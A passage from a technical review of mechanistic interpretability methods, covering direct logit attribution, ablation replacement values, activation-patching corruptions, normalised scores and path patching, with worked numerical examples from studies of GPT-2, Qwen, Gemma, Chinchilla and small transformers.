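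The division also separates what a head reads from what it writes. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for the heads that answer questions about a long text when the answer can't be copied from the relevant passage. In their illustration, the relevant words are "Eiffel Tower" and the answer is "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there but writes a good deal in that direction. A method based only on attention would pick the first head, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

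Gema and colleagues score a head by its contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length. To test the score, they replaced the queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) of the top-scoring heads with averages. Doing this to 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. With 50 heads chosen by the best existing method, which is based on attention, the overlap fell only to 0.292. But part of the gain came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text. When they kept that comparison and used attention weights in place of contributions, the overlap fell to 0.148. On the largest Gemma model, replacing the queries of heads chosen by this attention version harmed the answers more than using the heads chosen by contribution.

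The ablation result may be circular, because removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from irrelevant parts of the text. Performance hardly changed. This control helps, but it is imperfect because a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the relevant passage and lowers the answer's logit. Removing such a head should not hurt performance.

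An MLP's direct effect can be divided among its neurons. A neuron's share is its activation multiplied by the projection of its fixed output vector onto $u$, divided by $\sigma$. This helps because the total for a whole MLP can hide a lot of detail. Lieberum and colleagues found that most of the important MLPs in Chinchilla contributed strongly to one or two answer letters when those were correct, but contributed little or even did harm when another letter was correct.

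Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on records of solved Sudoku puzzles, in which each token places one digit in one cell. In the last MLP, they found 91 neurons that each activate when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. The projected output vector of such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by 3.00 on average and has almost no effect on other empty cells. So these neurons select the cell to fill next, after earlier layers have determined its digit.

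The neurons' share depends on which logits are compared. It would be nearly zero in a logit difference between two digits for the same cell, but a difference between placements in two cells would include the full boost.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 1,000 boards where two cells were ready to fill. On each board, they found the one or two neurons belonging to the cell the model was about to fill and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, leaving the other cell's neurons alone. The logit of the placement the model was about to make fell by 11.4, while that of the placement in the other cell rose by 0.66. The researchers got the boost of 3.00 by projecting the output vectors alone, so it is probably the boost per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of nearly 4 would account for the larger drop of 11.4.

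### Agreement with interventions

Those neurons are an easy test. No component follows the last MLP, so its direct and total effects can differ only through the normalisation. The Sudoku model's attention heads are a harder one, because several layers come after them. Attribution suggested that each head in the middle layers watches over a particular row, column or box, or a group of three. If a digit is already present there, the head lowers the logits for placing it there again. For three of these heads, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output with its average over other puzzles and let the later layers respond:

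| Head | Region it covers | Illegal moves in that region | Illegal moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing the head raised the average logits of illegal moves in its own region and slightly lowered them in a similar region used as a control. This confirms the sign and location of the effect but provides little evidence about its size, because the study doesn't compare each reading with the corresponding ablation effect and covers only three heads.

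Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that attribution, ablation and activation patching agreed. Their two-layer transformers learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. In models that saw mostly one task early in training, attribution gave most of the credit for copying the first symbol to the second layer's attention block, and most of the credit for copying the last symbol to that layer's MLP. Ablating the attention block cut accuracy to 2% on copying the first symbol and left it at 99% on copying the last. Restoring activations from a matched prompt suggested the same split. This agreement is unsurprising because the second layer is the last. Its attention block can affect the output only directly or through that layer's MLP, and the MLP can affect it only directly.

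Chinchilla is a more demanding case, with 80 layers of 64 heads each. Lieberum and colleagues averaged each component's direct effect over 128 prompts and used the results to select 32 heads and 13 MLPs from a total of 5,200 components. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. They also found heads among the 45 whose behaviour made sense. For example, the head with the largest direct effect attends from the last position to the correct letter and copies it.

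But the total effects of single components matched their readings only loosely, and those of the top two were much smaller than the readings. Attribution compares an output with zero, whereas the experiment replaced it with the output from a question with another correct letter. This difference in baseline should have made the total effects larger. The centred shares of the four letters add up to zero, so a head that gives the correct letter a share of $d$ gives each of the others $-d/3$ on average. If the head treats all four letters alike, swapping in its output from the other question should raise the new letter's share by $d + d/3$, so something else must have reduced the effect. The researchers mention two possible causes besides the response of later layers, namely side effects of mixing activations from two prompts and the frozen normalisation factor.

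The components that rank highest by one measure may not rank near the top by the other. Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that mattered most in activation patching. Only two heads were on both lists for Qwen3-8B, and three for Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that their heads matter as a group, and that we shouldn't assume each one is important by itself.

### Where the rankings came apart

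Nadaf's study of two reward models reports the weakest agreement. It ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks of each model by the size of their attribution, and again by the size of the change when a block's output came from the worse of two answers instead of the better one. It then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

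| Quality in which the answers differ | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

These figures come from very little data. Nadaf used about 695 pairs of answers per model elsewhere in the study, but only one pair for each quality here, or three per model. Each correlation is less well supported than its 64 blocks suggest, because they all come from the same pair of answers. Nadaf acknowledges that the individual numbers are only point estimates, but considers the overall conclusion robust.

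The two measurements also covered different parts of the network. Attribution read each block's output at the last token, while replacement changed the block's output at every token of the answer. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP ranked first by attribution, with 5.60 units of reward, and the first MLP ranked first by replacement, with 30.31. The first MLP's rank by replacement isn't surprising, because replacing its output throughout an answer changes much of the input to every later layer, whereas its output at the last token may have little direct effect on the reward.

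Nadaf found that the late MLPs had large attributions but almost no effect when replaced, and explains this by saying that parallel paths compensate for the change. That can't be true of the last MLP, because there is no later component to compensate for it. The gap there has to come from the normalisation, the choice of replacement, or the way the experiment lines up two answers that differ in wording. Without further tests, it's hard to say how much of the overall disagreement has similarly mundane causes.

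Even with better data, attribution and patching needn't rank components the same way. In Nadaf's terms, attribution measures what a component contributes to the score, and patching measures how far the score depends on it. A researcher may have good reasons to want only the first. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies prompts where some worked examples contradict the others, used attribution to find the heads that settle the conflict. Suppose an experimenter instead patches an earlier head that only detects the conflict, using its output from a consistent prompt. The later heads then have no conflict to settle and the answer improves, so the earlier head appears to have settled it. Attribution avoids this mistake because it measures what each head wrote given the input it actually received, but it would be the wrong tool for finding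 the head that detected the conflict.

Because attribution takes little compute, a common compromise is to use it to shortlist components and then intervene on those. Li and colleagues write the result of an ablation as the original logit difference, minus the summed projections of the ablated heads, plus a remainder that covers the normalisation and everything later components do in response. They can bound the error of attribution if the remainder is small, but they note that this is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from the additive structure of the residual stream. They started with the half of the model's 384 heads that had the largest attribution contrasts between two kinds of prompt, then used interventions to narrow these down to sets of 1 to 12. Ablating the final sets removed 66–92% of the effect under study, against 2–7% for random sets. This result is mostly due to the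 interventions and is only a weak test of attribution, which ruled out just half of the heads.

### An erased head that keeps its credit

In the experiments so far, it's often unclear why attribution and intervention disagree. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one failure to its source, in a 4-layer model called GELU-4L. The cause is erasure: as in the earlier toy circuit, later components cancel what an earlier one wrote. The head in question is L0H2 (layer 0, head 2). To follow its output $b$ through the network, they measured how much of it is present in another vector $a$:

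$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all of $b$ is still there and 0 if none of it is. For the residual stream, it rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

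To check that these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from their value input, which determines what a head writes rather than where it attends. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure is a reaction to what L0H2 wrote.

Attribution still credits L0H2, because it projects the head's output directly onto the logits as though that output were still present at the end. It also assigns negative contributions to the six later heads, so the total is correct. Across 30 text samples, the credit for L0H2 had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the later heads' credit that depended on L0H2. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the difference between the two most likely next tokens. A researcher who looks only at the largest entries could easily conclude, mistakenly, that L0H2 promotes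 one token and six other heads promote its rival.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to expose the problem. They picked four tokens whose directions happen to line up with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token a natural continuation. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Under attribution, L0H2 is credited with raising "bottom" relative to "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length 300 times, and the credit stayed the same. When they did this to the head with the most credit on each prompt, its credit changed drastically.

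Their conclusion that L0H2 makes no direct contribution to these predictions depends on the baseline. L0H2 does have a direct effect compared with zero, and attribution measures it correctly. But it has none compared with its own output on other text, since it writes much the same thing in this direction whatever the prompt is about. Separately, because of the erasure, little of L0H2's output reaches the end of the network, and the part that does can't reflect anything about cupboards because it is so constant across prompts.

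The researchers recommend averaging over varied prompts with different correct answers. A head that always favours "bottom" by the same amount gets a positive score where "bottom" is right and a negative one where "top" is right, so its average is near zero. They also recommend using activation patching alongside attribution, to capture indirect effects as well as direct ones.

The example concerns one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the tokens to make the failure visible, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Averaging wouldn't catch every case either. If a head writes the right answer on every prompt and later heads erase it every time, averaging would not reduce the head's measured direct effect. Showing how little of its output reaches the logits would require an intervention that lets the later heads respond.

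## What to put in the component's place

An experimenter who removes a component's output from a run has to put something in its place, even if only a vector of zeros. Every ablation score therefore compares the component's output with a replacement value. This is why the direct effect of the erased head L0H2 depended on the replacement value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement can harm a prediction by deleting information that later components needed or by "spoofing" those components, which means giving them false information. Suppose an experimenter replaces the output of head 9.9 on the Mary and John sentence with its output on a sentence about Alice and Bob. The later layers lose the head's evidence for "Mary", which is deletion, but they also receive evidence for "Alice", which is spoofing. Only the deletion reflects how much the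 model relied on the head's information, but the measured effect includes both.

### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on prompt $x$. Researchers mostly choose among five replacements:

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | Distance from the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | the whole output | nothing | large if the output is usually far from zero |
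| Mean ablation | average of $A$ over a set of prompts | whatever varies between the prompts | the average output | usually smaller, but perhaps no prompt produces the average |
| Resample ablation | $A$ on a random prompt from the set | whatever is specific to $x$ | the output's usual size and form | the value is normal but may not fit the other components' values |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that leaves the lowest loss | whatever varies between the prompts | the most useful constant | no fixed limit |
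| Counterfactual patching | $A$ on a matched prompt $x'$ | whatever differs between $x$ and $x'$ | whatever $x$ and $x'$ share | usually the smallest |

The constant in optimal ablation is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(A = a)),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary prediction and the loss $L$ measures how far the altered prediction is from it. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the networks themselves.

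These methods measure different things. Zero ablation shows what would happen if the component added nothing, which is what matters to someone who plans to delete it. Mean ablation measures how much it matters that the component responds to its input. Resample ablation measures how much harm the component does by responding to the wrong input. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do if the component always gave the same output. Using a counterfactual prompt measures how much of one particular change in the input reaches the output through the component.

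The score also depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. A name comes next in every Mary and John sentence, so an average over those sentences still contains that information. Replacing a head's output with an average over ordinary web text removes it, so the same head can get a larger score.

Counterfactual patching gives the experimenter the most control. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian version of the prompt locates the components that represent the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that represent the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates those that determine which fact the model recalls. Zero ablation affects all of these at once.

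However, Li and Janson point out that the two prompts usually have to match token by token, and that for many behaviours it's unclear how to construct such a pair. They also consider this method only a *partial* ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original prompt and may contain information that helps the model.

The names for these methods are not standardised. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" to mean inserting a value from a corrupted prompt, which they usually match closely to the original. Li and Janson use the term only for inserting a value from a random prompt.

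### One neuron with several scores

Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 5 on the clean prompt and an average activation of 4 over all prompts of this kind. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference, the experimenter freezes the normalisation factor, and no later component responds to the neuron. The effects of removing it are then

$$\text{zero: } 0.5 \times (0 - 5) = -2.5 \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } 0.5 \times (4 - 5) = -0.5$$

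If the neuron's activation on the matched counterfactual prompt is 1, patching in that value gives an effect of −2. Patching in an activation of 6 from a random prompt gives +0.5, which makes the neuron look harmful. All four numbers are correct measurements of the same neuron on the same prompt.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, the mean accounts for −2 of the −2.5. The researchers chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads in their preliminary experiments. The larger differences under zero ablation aren't necessarily more trustworthy, because it may separate the groups by doing more damage. The study treats a large effect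 only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

If the two answer tokens are the same on every prompt, the direct effects of mean ablation must average to zero over the prompts, because the activation's deviations from its mean cancel out. Zero ablation would give this neuron an average of −2. In the name task, the effects of mean ablation don't have to cancel, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt and the direction of comparison changes with it.

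### How much the choice matters in practice

Zero has no special meaning in a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, but in some models it is close to the mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this on units that respond to grammatical agreement, comparing each model's drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation across many grammatical phenomena. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

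The researchers found that mean activations were around 0.0001 or less in the models with high correlations, but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2. The near-perfect agreement in the first group is therefore unsurprising, because the two methods inserted almost the same value. The GPT-2 finding suggests that zero-ablation results from GPT-2, which dominated the early literature, need more caution than those from some newer models.

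*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results for whole attention heads in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Zero ablation of five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

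But the choice can also determine whether there is a finding at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that can perform a task when researchers ablate the rest. The study divides its inputs into bands and finds that circuits have a small advantage on the band they came from. This advantage is statistically significant in every model with resample ablation ($p \le 0.028$) and in none with mean ablation, and it disappears with zero ablation.

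The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result gives this some support, though a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. Zero ablation provides much weaker evidence in the models with at least 410 million parameters, because it reduced their accuracy to 2% or less on every band, leaving hardly any room for an advantage to appear.

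### Crossing the replacement with the type of effect

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, varied both the replacement value and the type of effect. They studied a head in Pythia-1.4B, an openly available language model, that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text and found the places where removing the head made the next token harder to predict. They then calculated how much of the total increase in loss came from places where the right token was a successor of this kind:

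| | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect effect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total effect | 27% | 30% |

The type of effect mattered much more than the choice between mean and resample ablation. For the direct effect, we should expect the two ablations to give similar results. With the normalisation frozen, the logits are linear in the head's output, so inserting many random outputs changes the logits by the same amount, on average, as inserting the average output once. The effect on the loss can still differ somewhat because the loss is not linear in the logits. The comparison didn't include zero ablation, which could have given quite different percentages.

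The results support the claim that successor predictions make up a much larger part of the head's direct effect than of its indirect effect. Gould and colleagues also take the small indirect percentages as some evidence that the head's influence on later components matters little for successors. But that depends on how large each effect is, which the percentages don't measure. If the indirect effect were ten times as large as the direct effect, 6.5% of it would exceed 38.2% of the direct effect.

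### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than any other method whose replacement is independent of the prompt. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component always outputs $a$. Optimal ablation uses the $a$ that minimizes $g$. If the replacement is random, the expected loss is an average of values of $g$, which can't be lower than that minimum. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

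They then compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the name task. Their counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random different ones. The middle column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and those from counterfactual patching. The last column expresses the loss under optimal ablation as a percentage of the loss under each method, for the median component:

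| Replacement | Correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal loss as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation did about nine times as much harm as the best constant. Since the constant contains no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute all the excess to spoofing. That attribution is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by the same amount on every prompt. The best constant can preserve this contribution, but zero ablation removes it. Someone deciding whether to delete the head would count that loss as real harm, even though the contribution contains no information about the prompt.

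The scores don't show whether a head helps or hurts, because the loss measures the distance from the model's own predictions. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the right name less likely, but removing them changes the predictions, so they get positive scores like helpful heads.

When optimal constants replaced everything outside the circuit, the best circuits of 1,000 connections had a 32% lower loss than with counterfactual patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. Under the other methods, automated search found circuits with fewer connections and an 84–85% lower loss than a circuit researchers had earlier worked out by hand for the same task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only a 29% lower loss. Li and Janson see this as evidence that the older methods had exaggerated the hand-made circuit's flaws.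 That is plausible, but the constants may also compensate for some of those flaws, since gradient descent adjusts them to make the remaining circuit work.

### Corrupting the prompt with noise or another word

Another common design works in the opposite direction. The experimenter corrupts the prompt, then restores one component's clean value and measures how far the output moves back toward the right answer. The choice of corruption determines what the clean value is compared with. The two directions can find different components, which matters for components whose effects aren't additive.

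Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the important words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". They tested both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. Noise gave the result the method had become known for, a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when words were replaced. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

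On the name task, the two methods also identified different sets of important heads. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the prediction, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise had disrupted the network. The heads that copy the right name normally place 58% of their attention on it. When noise was added to the second mention of the subject, these heads placed 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. When a word was replaced instead, they attended normally to whichever name was now correct.

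Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible. But they call their evidence tentative and do not claim that the results obtained with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave sharper peaks than adding noise did.

Noise can also remove too little information, because it is added to the original embedding rather than replacing it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant. GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% under noise. The constant also gave a sharper contrast between layers. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no five layers recovered more than 20.2% under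 noise. In layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise.

The results also depend on which word the experimenter replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, they missed most of the three main heads that copy the right name. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. The second design changes these names but keeps their positions the same, so it is better suited to finding heads that carry a name.

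### Normalised scores below 0 and above 1

To compare results across prompts, researchers often divide the effect of restoring a component by the whole effect of the corruption:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. Mueller and colleagues use the same form of ratio for whole circuits, where 0 is the score of a model with all its components ablated.

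Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If restoring a head raises the difference from −3.5 to −1.4, the head's score is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. Restoring a head that favors the wrong answer might lower the difference to −4.2, for a score of −0.1. Restoring the helpful components but not the harmful ones can give a score above 1. For instance, a logit difference of 4.2 gives a score of 1.1. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this makes circuits hard to judge. A circuit that contains only half of the helpful components may seem to recover the full performance if it also leaves out all the harmful ones.

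The ratio also becomes unstable if the corruption has little effect. When the clean and corrupted values are only 0.2 apart, a change of 1 gives a score of 5, so a few such prompts can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average effect by the average gap avoids this. Some researchers instead clip the scores to a fixed range, which hides whether a patch has overshot.

An intermediate score can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch may improve the logit difference by damaging the model, because the corrupted model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. In the example above, a patch that destroyed all information about the names might bring the logit difference to zero. Its score would be 0.5, the same as for a patch that restored half of the right computation.

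A different problem with probability is that it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant below about −0.027. But on prompts with a replaced word, the right name's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most that much. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability was 0.0005, and neither of the two main harmful heads could be identified from it, although both could still be identified from the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability for this reason.

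### States that the network never normally reaches

Disrupted attention under noise is an example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including activation patching, push activations outside their natural distribution. Some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. Even an ordinary replacement value can be a problem. If two activations always rise and fall together, replacing only one with its value from another prompt produces a combination that the network never encounters. Mueller and colleagues argue for counterfactual patching because it sets components only to values they would actually take, but this does not fully avoid the problem.

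An abnormal activation is harmless if its abnormal features don't affect the later layers. It is "pernicious" if it triggers a computation that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. The output then changes in a way that reveals little about how the network normally works.

Nadaf's library for reward models includes a test for this. It records a component's activations in ordinary runs and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then measures the distance of a patched activation $a$ from the mean, allowing for how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

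$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

The library flags activations with a distance above 2, and labels them pernicious if the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. Both thresholds are questionable. In a normal distribution with 100 dimensions, a typical point has a distance of about 10, so the default setting would flag ordinary activations. A patch can also pass the 10% threshold because the component is important. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that the field lacked cases where researchers know which interventions are pernicious, and provides some for testing such detectors.

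### Removing the right numbers

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines a more basic error, which is setting the wrong numbers to zero. Experimenters usually ablate a head with a *hook*, a short piece of code that changes values during a run. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads first produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by its output matrix. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication removes the head. Huang found a faulty hook in an existing program that sets 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each number already contains contributions from all 12 heads.

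Setting one number in a block's output to zero does not remove a head. Suppose a block has two heads, where the first adds (1, 2) to the residual stream and the second adds (3, −1), so the block's output is (4, 1). Removing the first head leaves (3, −1). Setting the first number of the output to zero leaves (0, 1), which still contains part of what each head added.

Huang tested both hooks on a task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057, and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty hook produces no error message and still changes the model's output.

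The output metric can also hide effects. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, its accuracy was 99.5% and could fall, but an ablation could also make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. The advice against using probability doesn't apply to log-probability, which keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

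Choosing the heads with the largest effects creates another problem, because some may rank highly by chance. Huang chose the top five heads using 100 copying examples, then measured their effects on 100 others. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random selections had as large an effect. The rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little to do with the selection in this case.

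The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was less clear. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the difference in effect between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$). The evidence was weaker still in a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance ($p = 0.274$). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did pass this test. Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb nearly everything that follows, so general disruption is a plausible explanation. Huang also used only zero ablation. Because GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero, some of the measured effect may come from losing the heads' constant output.

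### What a reported score has to include

To interpret an ablation score, readers need to know exactly which values the researchers changed, at which token positions, and what they inserted instead. If the replacement is an average, readers also need to know which prompts it came from, and if it comes from a counterfactual prompt, how that prompt differs from the original. Researchers should report whether later components and the normalisation factor could change in response to the intervention. They should also give the output metric before and after, because a fall of 2 in the logit difference leaves the right answer ahead if the difference started at 3.5 but not if it started at 1. If they selected the head for its large effect, they should also report its effect on new prompts and the effects of comparable heads.

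A report can give all of these details in a few sentences, as in this made-up example: "We multiplied head 9.9's output at the last token by the head's slice of the output matrix, then replaced the result with its average over 500 prompts with other names. We let later layers and the normalisation factor change in response. On 200 prompts that we had not used to select the head, the average logit difference fell from 3.5 to 2.9. When we did the same to random heads from the same layer, it fell by 0.1 on average."

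## Following the effect along chosen paths

An ablation changes what every later component receives, so its total effect combines all the routes from the component to the output. Suppose $A$ feeds $B$, and $C$ comes after both. Replacing $A$ will change $C$ if $C$ reads $A$ itself, but also if $C$ reads only $B$. Replacing the other components in turn doesn't always settle which it is. In these two small networks, $A$ is 1 in the ordinary run:

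| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | $A$ | $A$ |
| $C$ | $A$ | $B$ |
| Output $Y$ | $2B + C$ | $A + B + C$ |
| Effect of replacing $A$ with 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Effect of replacing $B$ with 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of replacing $C$ with 0 | −1 | −1 |

$C$ reads $A$ directly in the first network and only through $B$ in the second, yet all three total effects are the same. We can tell the networks apart by sending the change from $A$ to $C$ while keeping it away from $B$. This is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the name task.

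### Path patching in four runs

The experimenter picks an attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final vector or one of the three inputs of a later head. These inputs are the *query*, which the head computes at the position it writes to, and the *keys* and *values*, which it computes at every position it can read from. The match between query and keys determines the attention weights, and the values determine what the head copies. Patching each input separately shows whether the sender affects where the receiver attends or what it copies from there.

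The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output from run 1, freezing every other head at its value from run 2. Save what each receiver would have computed from the altered stream.
4. Run the clean prompt with the sender back at its ordinary value. Insert the saved values at the receivers and let everything after them respond.

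The path's effect is the output of run 4 minus the output of run 2. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

For a worked example, take three heads with

$$B = 2A, \qquad C = A + B, \qquad Y = A + B + C$$

where $A$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual one. To measure the path from $A$ to $C$, the four runs give:

| Run | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
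| 1. Counterfactual prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2. Clean prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3. $A$ from run 1, $B$ frozen | 1 | 4 | 5 (saved) | not used |
| 4. $C$ from run 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

The effect is 11 − 12 = −1. Replacing $A$ outright has a total effect of −6, which we can split among four paths: −1 directly to the output, −2 through $B$, −1 through $C$, and −2 through $B$ and then $C$. The path effects add up to the total because this network is linear, and they generally wouldn't in a nonlinear one.

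### Routes through the MLPs

Run 3 freezes only the attention heads, so the MLPs and the normalisation still respond to the change, which can alter the result considerably. Suppose $B$ in the example is an MLP. In run 3 it recomputes its output as 2, so the experimenter saves a value of 3 for $C$. Run 4 then gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, and the measured effect of the path from $A$ to $C$ is −3 instead of −1 because it includes the route through $B$.

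The same thing happens when the receiver is the final vector. Wang and colleagues describe the result as the head's direct effect on the logits, but it includes the later MLPs' responses to the head. In the example this effect is −3, but it would be −1 under the definition in which every other component is held fixed.

Both numbers are valid, because whether an effect is direct depends on which components are treated as nodes, and here only the attention heads are. A direct effect from path patching may therefore not match one from direct logit attribution. For head 9.9, path patching includes the responses of the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11, which direct logit attribution excludes.

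The size of this difference in GPT-2 small is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well after they removed any single MLP other than the first, but could not do it after they removed all the later ones together. So the MLPs matter collectively, but this doesn't show how much of one head's effect passes through them. An experimenter can measure that by repeating run 3 with the MLPs frozen too and comparing the results.

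### Tracing the name task backwards

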